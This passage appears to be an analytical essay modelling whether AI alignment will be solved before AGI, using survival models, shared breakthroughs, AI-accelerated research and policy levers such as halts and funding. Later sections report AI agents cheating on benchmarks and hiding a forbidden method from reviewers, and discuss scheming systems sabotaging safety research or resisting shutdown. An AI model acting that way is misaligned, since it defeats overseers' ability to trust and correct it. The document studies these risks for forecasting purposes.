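The two dates may move together partly because the same unknown facts affect both problems. If it is easy to understand how neural networks learn, for example, both alignment and AGI may be easier than they look. If talented people and money keep flowing into AI, both fields may benefit.

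The time-invariant rule can represent this, because it is equivalent to giving each problem a constant but unknown hazard rate. *Multiple risk factor dependence structures* (Su and Furman, 2016) uses models of this type for company defaults. The companies' default dates depend on shared risk factors of unknown strength, such as the state of the economy, and are independent given the strength of those factors.

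In the race, suppose that a single unknown factor multiplies both hazard rates. If the factor is high, both problems are easy, and if it is low, both are hard. Each problem keeps its own elapsed-time prior, but the joint survival function changes. The chance that alignment has no solution after s years and AGI has not arrived after t years becomes

1 / (1 + s/a + t/b)

instead of the product of a / (a + s) and b / (b + t). Since the factor multiplies both rates, it drops out of the ratio between them, and the race simplifies to

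solved-first probability = b / (a + b)

With ages 26 and 70 this is 70/96, or 73%, compared with 66% under independence.

A shared factor moves the probability away from one half because the two rates no longer vary separately. When the rates are independent, alignment's expected rate is higher than AGI's, but in a good number of cases its actual rate is much lower, and these cases pull the average towards one half. The middle half of alignment's chances of coming first then runs from 47% to 89%. With a shared factor, alignment's rate is always 2.7 times AGI's, so its chance of coming first is 73% in every case.

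A shared factor therefore raises the chance of whichever problem is already more likely to be solved first. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 for AGI and a more pessimistic 1/1000 for alignment, the effective ages are 370 and 1,012. Alignment then has a 34% chance of coming first if the two dates are independent, and 27% if they share a factor. If the two ages are equal, the chance is one half in both cases.

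Common causes have a fairly small effect on the estimate. If each rate is the sum of a shared part and a separate part of the same typical size, the probability that alignment is solved first, with ages 26 and 70, is about 69%. If alignment is instead hard exactly when AGI is easy, the probability is still about 63%. The Makarov bounds are much wider than this range because they allow any pairing of dates, whereas here the order is still random once the rates are fixed.

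Shared rates matter more when we replace the AGI prior with a forecast, because the forecast is then also evidence about how soon alignment will be solved. Suppose we learn that AGI will arrive in exactly six years. An elapsed-time prior counted from 1956 gives AGI only an 8% chance of arriving within six years, so such an early date suggests that the shared factor is high and that alignment is also easier than its age implies. This update raises the probability that alignment is solved first from 19% to 32%.

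This is the most hopeful result a shared factor gives, but it depends on why AGI is close. If AGI is close mainly because coding and benchmark tasks are easy to check, this may do little to speed up alignment, where checking is the hard part.

Nobody can estimate how much the two rates depend on common causes from a single pair of problems that are both unsolved. Credit analysts can make better estimates for company defaults because they have records of many companies. Su and Furman point out that models with only a shared unknown rate can't produce strong correlations, which agrees with evidence that one popular credit model underestimates how often defaults cluster. A single event that hits several companies at once can also cause clustering.

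### One breakthrough that delivers both

In 1967 the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a model of such events. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it using three independent clocks. One makes the first component fail, another makes the second fail, and the third is a common shock that makes both fail at the same moment. Life insurers use the model for families whose members might die in the same accident. Su and Furman's example from finance is the default of 24 railway companies on 21 June 1970.

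In the race between alignment and AGI, the common shock is a breakthrough that delivers both. A theory of how networks acquire goals and how they behave outside their training might be one, because developers could use it to build more capable systems and to control what those systems pursue.

Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a breakthrough that solves only alignment, a 10% chance of one that delivers only AGI, and a 3% chance of one that delivers both. The chance that each kind of breakthrough comes first is its share of the 15% total. Alignment is therefore strictly first 13% of the time (2/15), the two tie 20% of the time (3/15), and AGI is strictly first 67% of the time (10/15).

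Taken separately, alignment has a rate of 5% and AGI has a rate of 13%. If the two are independent, alignment has a 28% chance of coming first. The table keeps both rates fixed and changes only how much of them comes from shared breakthroughs.

| Yearly rate of common breakthroughs | Alignment strictly first | Tie | AGI strictly first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (independence) | 28% | 0% | 72% |
| 1% | 24% | 6% | 71% |
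| 3% | 13% | 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 0% | 38% | 62% |

Common breakthroughs reduce the chance that either problem is solved strictly first, but they reduce alignment's chance much more because its rate was lower. In the last row, every way of solving alignment also delivers AGI, so alignment can be solved at the same time as AGI arrives but never before.

Some people think the last row is close to the truth. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes an argument that alignment is too broad a goal to separate from AGI, because people prefer smarter models and so training AI to satisfy human preferences also trains it to be smarter. The paper treats this as one of several unreliable intuitive arguments. The argument applies less to the definition of alignment used here, since a system can reliably pursue what its developers intend without being especially clever. But the solution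 also has to work on systems at least as capable as AGI, and if researchers can develop it only by building such systems, the last row would be close to the truth.

#### Who benefits from a tie

If every tie counts as a success for alignment, the 3% rate of common breakthroughs raises the chance that alignment is solved in time from 28% to 33%. If every tie counts as a failure, it lowers the chance to 13%. Common breakthroughs raise the chance only if more than about 72% of ties count as successes.

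In practice a breakthrough would be an idea, and both problems would need more work afterwards. Alignment researchers would have to turn the idea into a ready-to-use method, and AGI developers would have to train a system with it and make that system cheap enough to count as AGI. Suppose each of these takes a random time with a constant hazard rate. Alignment would then win 72% of the ties if its remaining work went about 2.6 times as fast as the remaining AGI work. If it went only twice as fast, alignment would win two thirds of the ties and its overall chance would be about 27%, slightly below the figure for independence. These figures ignore the small chance that a separate breakthrough settles the race in the meantime.

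The developer's choices also matter, but the model leaves them out. If one company makes the breakthrough and keeps it secret, it could finish the alignment method before it trains the more capable system. If the idea spreads quickly, rivals could start training at once, and the developers who cared least about alignment would probably finish first.

If AGI arrives before alignment is solved, a short gap is better than a long one. People may be able to restrict the system for a few months until the alignment method is ready, but restricting it for decades would be much harder.

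The rate of common breakthroughs is the hardest quantity here to estimate. Insurers can count accidents that killed several members of a family, but no breakthrough has yet delivered both alignment and AGI. Partial examples, such as a training method that made models both more obedient and more useful, show that one idea can advance both problems, but not how often one idea would complete both.

### Alignment research that needs nearly general models

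The two dates are linked more directly if alignment researchers need capable models to study. One respondent to the 2022 survey behind the contest essay argued that people are unlikely to solve alignment independently of AGI, because research goes dramatically faster when they can experiment on AI systems and get more than one try.

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, supports this. Alignment researchers wanted to apply it to language models, but the early models were too weak. Amodei, who started a safety team at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, has said that OpenAI scaled up its language models to make them smart enough for RLHF.

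Suppose useful alignment research becomes possible only two years before AGI arrives, because earlier models are too unlike AGI. Alignment's age is still 26 when this window opens, so the time-invariant rule gives a 2/28, or 7%, chance that it is solved before AGI arrives. Treating the two dates as independent gives 19% in the base case, where AGI is six years away.

The loss is larger if AGI is further away. With AGI in 24 years, assuming independence gives 48%, but a two-year window still gives 7%. Most of the solved-first probability in the mixed race came from late AGI dates, and a forecaster who believes that useful research has to wait for nearly general models should remove most of it. For that forecaster, the length of the window matters far more than the date of AGI.

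Research on more capable models may also be more productive, which would raise the chance. Each year in the window would have to produce as much progress as three ordinary years to bring the chance back to 19% if AGI is six years away, and as much as twelve to bring it back to 48% if AGI is 24 years away. A year of work on a system that closely resembles AGI could plausibly match three years of work on one that doesn't, but twelve is harder to believe.

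The definition of AGI arrival includes a cost condition, so researchers could have some time before arrival to study a system that is equally capable but still too expensive to qualify.

Researchers can measure part of this link by developing an alignment method on one generation of models and testing whether it still works on the next. If methods usually carry over, useful research doesn't have to wait for more advanced models, and the window is longer than two years. If they usually fail, the window is short, and nobody can test in advance whether a method will carry over to AGI itself.

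### Alignment work that speeds up AGI

Alignment researchers who need more capable models may end up building them, as Amodei's team did at OpenAI. RLHF was one of the team's reasons. Chris Olah, who also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, has said that scaling was part of the safety team's programme because the team wanted to forecast AI trends and thought this would help people take safety seriously. The larger models also brought AGI closer.

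RLHF itself may have done the same. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and the product's success in late 2022 brought a rush of investment into AI. How much of this was due to RLHF is disputed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method, argued in January 2023 that it was not very important to AI companies' profits at that time, because simpler training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well.

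In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), one reader found this confusing because ChatGPT had just come out and, in the reader's view, differed from GPT-3 mainly in having RLHF. The reply was that RLHF gave a real but modest gain over the earlier training method, and that a ChatGPT trained on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* roughly estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Another calculated that this would add 2–5% to total AI investment of $200–500 billion and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, but thought that ChatGPT had other accelerating effects too.

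In the base case, bringing AGI forward by two weeks lowers the solved-first probability by about 0.1 percentage points. Bringing it forward by a year lowers the probability from 19% to 16%. These figures don't account for any benefit RLHF had for alignment, which nobody has measured, or for the chance that someone else would have developed RLHF soon anyway.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, rejects that last defence in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It uses Christiano's post as an example of the argument that pushing capabilities doesn't matter if others will soon do the same. It also rejects the argument for getting as much ability as possible out of existing systems so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture thinks the harms are much larger than they may appear, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities. The race gives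 some support to this view, because small accelerations add up. Twenty-six projects that each bring AGI forward by two weeks together bring it forward by a year.

Alignment work raises the chance that alignment is solved first if it brings alignment closer by more than it brings AGI closer. In Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, a key goal is to "differentially accelerate" safety work. To pursue that goal, a company has to know how much each project contributes to both alignment and AGI.

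One way to look for common causes is to check whether measures of alignment rise with general ability. Ren and colleagues did this with 26 chat models. They combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then compared the models' ranking on it with their rankings on two common tests of alignment with human preferences.

| Alignment test | How it works | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
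|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An AI grades answers to 80 multi-part questions | 79% | 80% |
| Chatbot Arena | People vote for the better of two answers | 62% | 62% |

For comparison, the correlation between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 82%. On MT-Bench, some of the best models without chat training beat many models that had it. Ren and colleagues conclude that a company can raise its scores on these tests just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety.

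If the tests measure alignment well, the finding suggests that alignment improves as a by-product of capability, so a forecaster who sees AGI getting closer should also expect alignment to get closer. If they mostly measure general ability, good scores are no evidence that alignment is close. The second reading is more likely for these tests, because a model can give answers that people like without being reliable when nobody is checking. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that if the dangerous failures persist as models become more capable, these tests don't capture them.

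The correlations can't be used directly in a race formula, because they compare different models at roughly the same time and the formula requires knowing how the two dates are related. They are also from 2024, and results from the automated auditing that Leike describes might correlate less with general ability. Repeating the comparison with such audits on each new generation of models would show whether alignment is improving more than the gain in capability alone would predict.

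## When AI does the research

AI companies want AI systems to do more and more of the research that produces the next systems. This would speed up both alignment and capabilities research, so AI help is another common cause of the dates when alignment is solved and AGI arrives. Its effect on which comes first depends on how much it speeds up each field relative to the other.

### An equal speed-up leaves the order unchanged

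Suppose alignment still needs x years of progress at today's pace and AGI still needs y. Nobody knows either number. Suppose also that AI multiplies the speed of both fields by the same factor at every moment. The factor, m(u) at time u, might start at 1, jump to 10 and later climb to 1,000. After t calendar years, each field has made this many years of progress:

M(t) = ∫ m(u) du, for u from 0 to t

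Someone solves alignment when M(t) reaches x, and AGI arrives when M(t) reaches y. Because M(t) only rises, alignment comes first exactly when x is smaller than y, whatever the value of m.

This holds for every possible pair of x and y, so the acceleration doesn't change the solved-first probability, whatever we believe about x and y, including that they depend on each other. This is true even if AI improves itself faster and faster without limit, provided that alignment research speeds up just as much.

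In the base case, six years of capabilities work remain and alignment has a 6/32, or 19%, chance of being solved first. If both fields become ten times faster after five years, the last year of capabilities work takes about five weeks. Alignment research also makes a year of progress in those five weeks, so it still makes six years of progress in total and the chance is still 19%.

With AI doing the research, an alignment solution that would have come two years after AGI comes about ten weeks after it, and people might manage to restrict the system for that long. A solution that would have come two years before AGI comes only about a year and five weeks before it, which leaves developers less time to find out whether it works.

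Gao worries that if alignment is behind when AI starts doing most of the research, automation will keep it behind. The proof supports him, because alignment could then overtake capabilities only by gaining more from AI than capabilities research does. He considers two ways this could happen but doubts both. Extra labour might help alignment more, because alignment progress comes mostly from ideas and capabilities progress mostly from adding hardware. But plentiful AI engineering could let capabilities researchers get far more out of the same hardware. Companies might also assign more of their AI researchers to alignment, but companies that planned to do so later would probably be spending more on alignment already.

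*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* presents automated alignment research as the reply to the worry that AI progress will become too fast for alignment to keep up. The reply is correct, but if AI speeds up alignment research only as much as it speeds up capabilities research, the chance of solving alignment first just returns to its earlier value of 19%.

The proof also assumes that both dates depend only on research. If AGI has to wait for a data centre that takes six years to build, faster research can't bring AGI forward, but it can still bring the alignment solution forward.

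### When one field gains more

Suppose AI makes alignment research ten times faster in the last year before AGI and does not speed up capabilities research. Alignment then gets five ordinary years and one year worth ten, or 15 years of progress. The chance that alignment is solved first rises from 19% to 15/41, or 37%.

For other cases, let s be the capabilities work done before AI help begins and w the capabilities work left after that, both in years at today's pace. Let m be the research speed-up for alignment and c the speed-up for capabilities. The remaining capabilities work takes w/c calendar years, and alignment makes m years of progress in each of them, so

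years of alignment progress before AGI = s + w · (m/c)

Only the ratio of the two speed-ups matters. The table applies this to the base case, with alignment counted from 2000.

| Alignment speed-up divided by capabilities speed-up | AI help covers the last year of capabilities work | AI help covers the last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 13% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 24% | 32% |
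| 10 | 37% | 56% |

If AI helps with research only in the last year, an advantage for capabilities can reduce alignment's six years by at most one, while an equally large advantage for alignment adds nine years. The possible loss grows if AI help starts earlier.

Timing has the same effect. If AI speeds up alignment research tenfold one year before it does the same for capabilities research, alignment gets 15 years of progress and a 37% chance of being solved before AGI. If the alignment speedup comes one year after the capabilities speedup, AGI arrives about five weeks after capabilities research speeds up, before alignment gets any help, and the chance is 16%.

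These gains depend on the age we assign to alignment. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives an effective age of 312, and the tenfold year then raises the probability of solving alignment only from 1.9% to 4.6%.

So far, "six years" has meant six years of capabilities work at today's pace, but many published AGI forecasts, including those of Lifland and colleagues, already allow for AI speeding up capabilities research. If a forecaster says AGI is six calendar years away and expects the last of those years to be ten times faster, then 15 years of capabilities work remain at today's pace. The chance that alignment is solved first is 37% if alignment research gets the same speedup and 19% if it gets none. Anyone who combines such a forecast with an elapsed-time prior in ordinary calendar years is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that AI will speed up capabilities research but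 not alignment research.

### Which field is easier to automate

One researcher spent about a week forecasting which areas of AI research would be the first to become ten times faster. He chose five safety areas and five capabilities areas, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI can speed the area up more easily. He skimmed papers from each area before rating it, then combined his ratings with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own five thirds as much weight as the AI ratings.

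He then weighted the factors by how important he thought they were. The group averages in this table are calculated from his scores.

| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capabilities areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
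| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

A scheming AI secretly works against the people using it, for example by sabotaging safety research. On the weighted average, capabilities research is easier to speed up than safety research, and one prediction is that most capabilities areas will become ten times faster before most safety areas do.

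The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, because capabilities research has much clearer feedback while safety research needs much less computing power. Most of the 1.24-point gap therefore comes from the lighter factors. The result would reverse if the weight on labour were a little more than doubled. He says the conclusions are sensitive to the weights and that he is quite uncertain about them. The scores also give only an order, so the 1.24-point gap can't be converted into months or a value for m/c.

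The safety average is probably higher than the average for alignment alone. The two highest-scoring safety areas are tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control, which means restraining systems that may be misaligned (5.78). Both could reduce risk without bringing an alignment solution closer. The other three areas, which average 4.78, are interpretability, or working out what happens inside a network (5.53); scalable oversight, or supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge (4.76); and alignment theory (4.04).

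#### What commenters disputed

One commenter thought the scores for task length were wrong for the more advanced AI systems that would do the research. If an AI already does well on most week-long tasks, capabilities researchers need to give it longer tasks to find out whether a change has made it better, and each test then takes weeks. They can speed this up only with a substitute measure that is quicker to run. Alignment researchers can still study many questions with tasks that last minutes or hours. They already rely on substitutes because they could never run the most direct test of alignment, which is to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does.

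The commenter admitted that the argument doesn't apply to making training cheaper, where the AI's ability stays the same, or to pre-training, which already has a good measure that is easy to compute. On reflection, he thought the point belonged under feedback. If he is right, the largest advantage of capabilities research should shrink as AI systems improve.

He also objected to treating scheming as a fixed penalty, since there is a good chance that the AI systems won't scheme at all. On this view, alignment will probably either speed up about as much as capabilities or fall behind. The researcher agreed that a better model would include both outcomes, but replied that his conclusion holds without the scheming factor. Removing it reduces the gap to 0.94 points.

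Another commenter suggested a factor for work where quantity matters more than quality. For example, many clumsy examples of AI sabotage can help researchers design ways to catch it, whereas many mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are almost useless. The researcher accepted this, though the factor mainly favours control research and tests for dangerous capabilities.

### What companies and outsiders measured in 2026

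Several groups have since measured how much research AI can do. The most direct evidence about alignment is from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could fix ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt on a single chip. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks but not the test questions, and Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from them.

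On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. On the seven failures those ideas covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for each person.

The comparison favours the agents, since they could see their scores and try again, while the people could not revise their submitted ideas. An agent's result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison, and that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

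In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The early version then scored 65% on an automated audit, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. This is a small example of a less capable system helping to align a more capable one, which automated alignment would need, but it covers only the ten failures that the audit measured.

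Agents did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

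The agents tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with over half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues work outside the AI companies and have released most of the material for others to judge. The weaknesses they found would slow both fields, and alignment probably more, because more of alignment research consists of deciding what evidence would settle a question. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI scores rose from about 20% to near-perfect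 in fifteen months on a test of reproducing published results, where the right answer already exists.

#### How much AI is doing inside the companies

Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines "leading" as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, AI did large parts under close direction or worked more independently, but it did none of the work fully on its own.

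IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude studied how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic supplied the tasks, the method and the grader. An index of this kind also measures how work is divided between people and AI, so a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without making a quarter more progress.

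Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its research computing and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. This is weak evidence that its safety work uses AI at least as readily as its other research. The company warns that computing power is a poor measure of attention to safety, since safety research often needs less of it.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own by mid-August. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and planning made up a tiny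 share of what the agents wrote. These are the company's own measurements. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these figures suggest, because the work that AI can't do becomes the bottleneck. It also says it can't assume that alignment will keep pace.

Public benchmarks measure capabilities progress more directly. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes Anthropic's estimates of how fast its models improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the trend changed with Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it changed with Opus 4.6, progress became 4.28 times as fast, but that figure covers only the two months before Claude Mythos Preview. Neither estimate establishes a lasting doubling. METR later found an increase of 1.9 times, close to the first estimate.

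If capabilities research went twice as fast from now on and alignment research gained nothing, the base-case chance that alignment is solved before AGI would fall from 19% to 10%. A modest speed-up that starts now lowers the chance more than a tenfold one in the final year. This is one reason METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is relevant to the estimate. It criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and notes that surveys of staff about their own productivity are hard to calibrate.

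#### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Better algorithms make more capable models, and those models help find better algorithms. Each link in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities around the loop to get its strength, then add the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually negative because good ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is greater than one.

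With current data, this requires each extra point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Their estimate relies on what staff say about their own productivity, and such reports range from 1.4–2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to 4 times in Anthropic's staff survey. They say the trend is clearer than the size of the effect.

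Even a self-sustaining acceleration would not change whether alignment or AGI comes first if it sped up alignment and capabilities research equally. Alignment's odds would fall under what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow progress, in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Capabilities research would then speed up repeatedly while alignment research gained little. But if experiments that need a lot of computing power limit capabilities research, extra AI labour would help alignment research more than capabilities research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, but evidence on how well labour can substitute for computing power is inconclusive.

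### Work that people cannot check

All of these measurements count AI work at face value. Suppose that AI makes alignment research appear ten times faster in the last year, but the work is worth only 30% of its face value because some of it is wrong and nobody can tell which part. The real speed-up is then threefold, so alignment gets eight years of progress and its chance of coming first is 8/34, or about 24%, instead of 37%. At 10% of face value, there is no speed-up.

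The 30% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true figure. Human checking can have the same effect. If a quarter of alignment research is checking that AI can't speed up, and the rest gets ten times faster, the research as a whole gets 3.1 times faster, which also gives about 24%. However fast the AI gets, the overall speedup can't exceed four times. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes how human review already constrains ordinary programming.

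If capabilities research is also ten times faster and its results are easy to check, discounting alignment work lowers the estimate from 24% to 17%, which is less than if AI had helped neither field.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), gives reasons to expect such a discount even if the AI isn't scheming. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it and adjust. Alignment researchers can't deploy a powerful system to see whether it does harm, so they test weaker models or look for warning signs, then judge what the results mean for the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call these judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" because they have no clear criteria and people get them systematically wrong.

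Training an AI to win human approval on these tasks would tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. These mistakes may also be unlike human ones, and copies of the same model would tend to share them. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they share one flaw, the chance could be as high as 20%, and a company that wrongly assumed independence would be overconfident.

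Current systems provide some evidence for the concern. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents produced. In most cases the agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in some they tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also warn that harder alignment failures may show up only after days of work, which could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

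A discount on progress accounts for the time wasted on obviously wrong research, but not for the harm that convincing errors could do. A company could mistake wrong research for an alignment solution and deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. This outcome counts as a failure in the solved-first probability.

#### Judging the work or judging the worker

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a proof or an experiment, from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI and how developers made it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis relies partly on the doctor's training. An engineer can test a bridge design regardless of who drew it.

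How people can evaluate research depends on what kind it is. Carlsmith distinguishes work that tries to raise a number, ordinary science with experiments, and conceptual research, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. The tasks in Chen and colleagues' study are of the first type, which people can judge mainly by output. Conceptual alignment research is the hardest to judge by output, so people would have to trust the AI more, but alignment research is supposed to determine whether they can trust it.

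There are two ways out of the circle, though Bowkis and colleagues think both face unsolved problems. Developers could train an AI on research that people can check and hope its good habits carry over to research they can't. They could also break a difficult judgement into easier pieces, or have AI systems debate it, so that people can evaluate the output. Progress on either would justify a smaller discount on alignment work done by AI.

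Carlsmith thinks automating alignment research is worthwhile because human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI systems could do this research as well as the best human experts, and people could trust them, they would achieve at least as much as human researchers could alone, and much sooner. Even if that fails, automated research could produce evidence that a system is dangerous.

### AGI or superintelligence as the finish line

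If alignment has to be solved before AGI arrives, only AI systems short of AGI can help solve it. Moving the deadline to superintelligence would let AGI help too, so the estimate could include the most productive period of alignment research.

By the equal speed-up result, how much this adds depends on the amount of capabilities work between AGI and superintelligence, measured at today's pace. The number of months between them is a poor guide. If capabilities and alignment research are both ten times faster, five years of capabilities work takes six months, and alignment research makes five years of progress in that time. This table adds the extra work to the base case's six years. The last two columns assume that alignment research is also ten times faster, and count its results at full value or at 30%.

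| Capabilities work from AGI to superintelligence | Time it takes at ten times the speed | Alignment solved first, full value | Alignment solved first, 30% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 weeks | 21% | 20% |
| 5 years | 6 months | 30% | 22% |
| 20 years | 2 years | 50% | 32% |

People disagree about which row is closest to the truth. The first row fits the view that it takes little research for AI to go from automating its own development to being impossible to stop. One commenter on plans for automated alignment thinks it may take a very large amount, especially if progress after AGI is fairly slow, which would support the last row.

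Aligning a superintelligence may also be harder than aligning the first AGI. If the 26 years describe the easier task, the estimate for the harder one should use a larger age. Doubling the age to 52 years lowers the 30% in the table to 17%, which is less than the original 19%. To try to avoid this, Leike proposes splitting the problem into manageable steps by aligning an AI researcher that can then work out how to align its successors.

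The extra time exists only if people can still use and correct the AGI. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes the opportunity as a period before AI has both the ability and the motive to take over. By assumption, alignment is unsolved when this period starts, so nobody can reliably align the systems doing the research. A system that overstates its results but accepts correction could still do useful work, though the work would be less valuable. A system that schemes could sabotage the research, and if it could also resist being shut down, there would be no extra time after AGI arrived.

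Companies would also have to spend the time on alignment. A company that assigned nearly all of its AI researchers to capabilities would reach superintelligence sooner, having done little alignment research, even if its AI systems were perfectly trustworthy.

A forecaster can account for these doubts by assigning a probability that the extra time is real. Suppose a forecaster expects 20 years of capabilities work between AGI and superintelligence, values AI alignment work at 30%, and sees a 50% chance that people can still correct the AGI. The probability that alignment is solved in time is then about 25%, halfway between the table's 32% and the base case's 19%.

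## What the race implies for delay, funding and choice of research

People can raise the chance that alignment is solved first by delaying AGI or by getting more alignment research done before it arrives. The race formula counts both as added years of progress. If alignment research makes t years' worth of progress, measured at today's pace, before AGI arrives, the chance that alignment is solved first is t / (26 + t), so a policy can be judged by how many years of progress it adds.

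### What each lever buys

In the base case, alignment gets six years of progress and has a 19% chance of being solved before AGI arrives. The table shows how this changes under several policies, none of which is a forecast. The last column uses the effective age of 312, for forecasters who think alignment looked very hard from the start.

| Policy | Years of alignment progress before AGI | Solved first, age 26 | Solved first, age 312 |
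|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 6 | 19% | 1.9% |
| One-year delay, alignment research at today's pace | 7 | 21% | 2.2% |
| One-year halt to capabilities, alignment research twice as fast | 8 | 24% | 2.5% |
| One-year halt to capabilities, alignment research ten times as fast | 16 | 38% | 4.9% |
| Twice the alignment effort for six years, progress proportional to effort | 12 | 32% | 3.7% |
| Twice the alignment effort for six years, progress growing with its square root | 8.5 | 25% | 2.6% |

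A one-year delay at today's pace adds about 2.5 percentage points. It adds nothing if it slows alignment research by the same factor.

The tenfold halt adds 19 points if alignment has made only six years of progress before it. If AI had instead made alignment research ten times faster in the year before the halt, without speeding up capabilities research, alignment would have 15 years of progress and a 37% chance of being solved. The halt would then raise that chance to 49%, a gain of 12 points, because each extra year of progress adds less than the one before.

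Both gains depend on how much AI speeds up alignment research. If AI makes it only three times faster, or ten times faster with 70% of the work worthless, the halt raises the base case by 7 points. Nobody has measured the speed-up for alignment research as a whole. METR found that capabilities progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times its earlier rate, and if alignment research sped up about as much, a halt now would add roughly 5 points.

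Doubling effort raises the chance of solving alignment before AGI by 13 percentage points if progress is proportional to effort, and by about 6 if it grows with the square root of effort. Davidson measures effort by the percentage growth in all the work done so far, which gives almost the same answer as the square root. On that measure, if the field grows by 20% a year anyway, doubling the new work produces the equivalent of 8.8 years of progress instead of six, which gives a 25% chance of solving alignment in time. New researchers also take time to become useful. If the extra people contribute nothing for two years, the gain is 9 points even when progress is proportional to effort.

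The policies reinforce each other because the extra researchers also work during a halt. A tenfold halt combined with doubled, proportional effort gives 32 years of progress and a 55% chance of solving alignment before AGI. That gain is slightly larger than the sum of the gains from each policy alone.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

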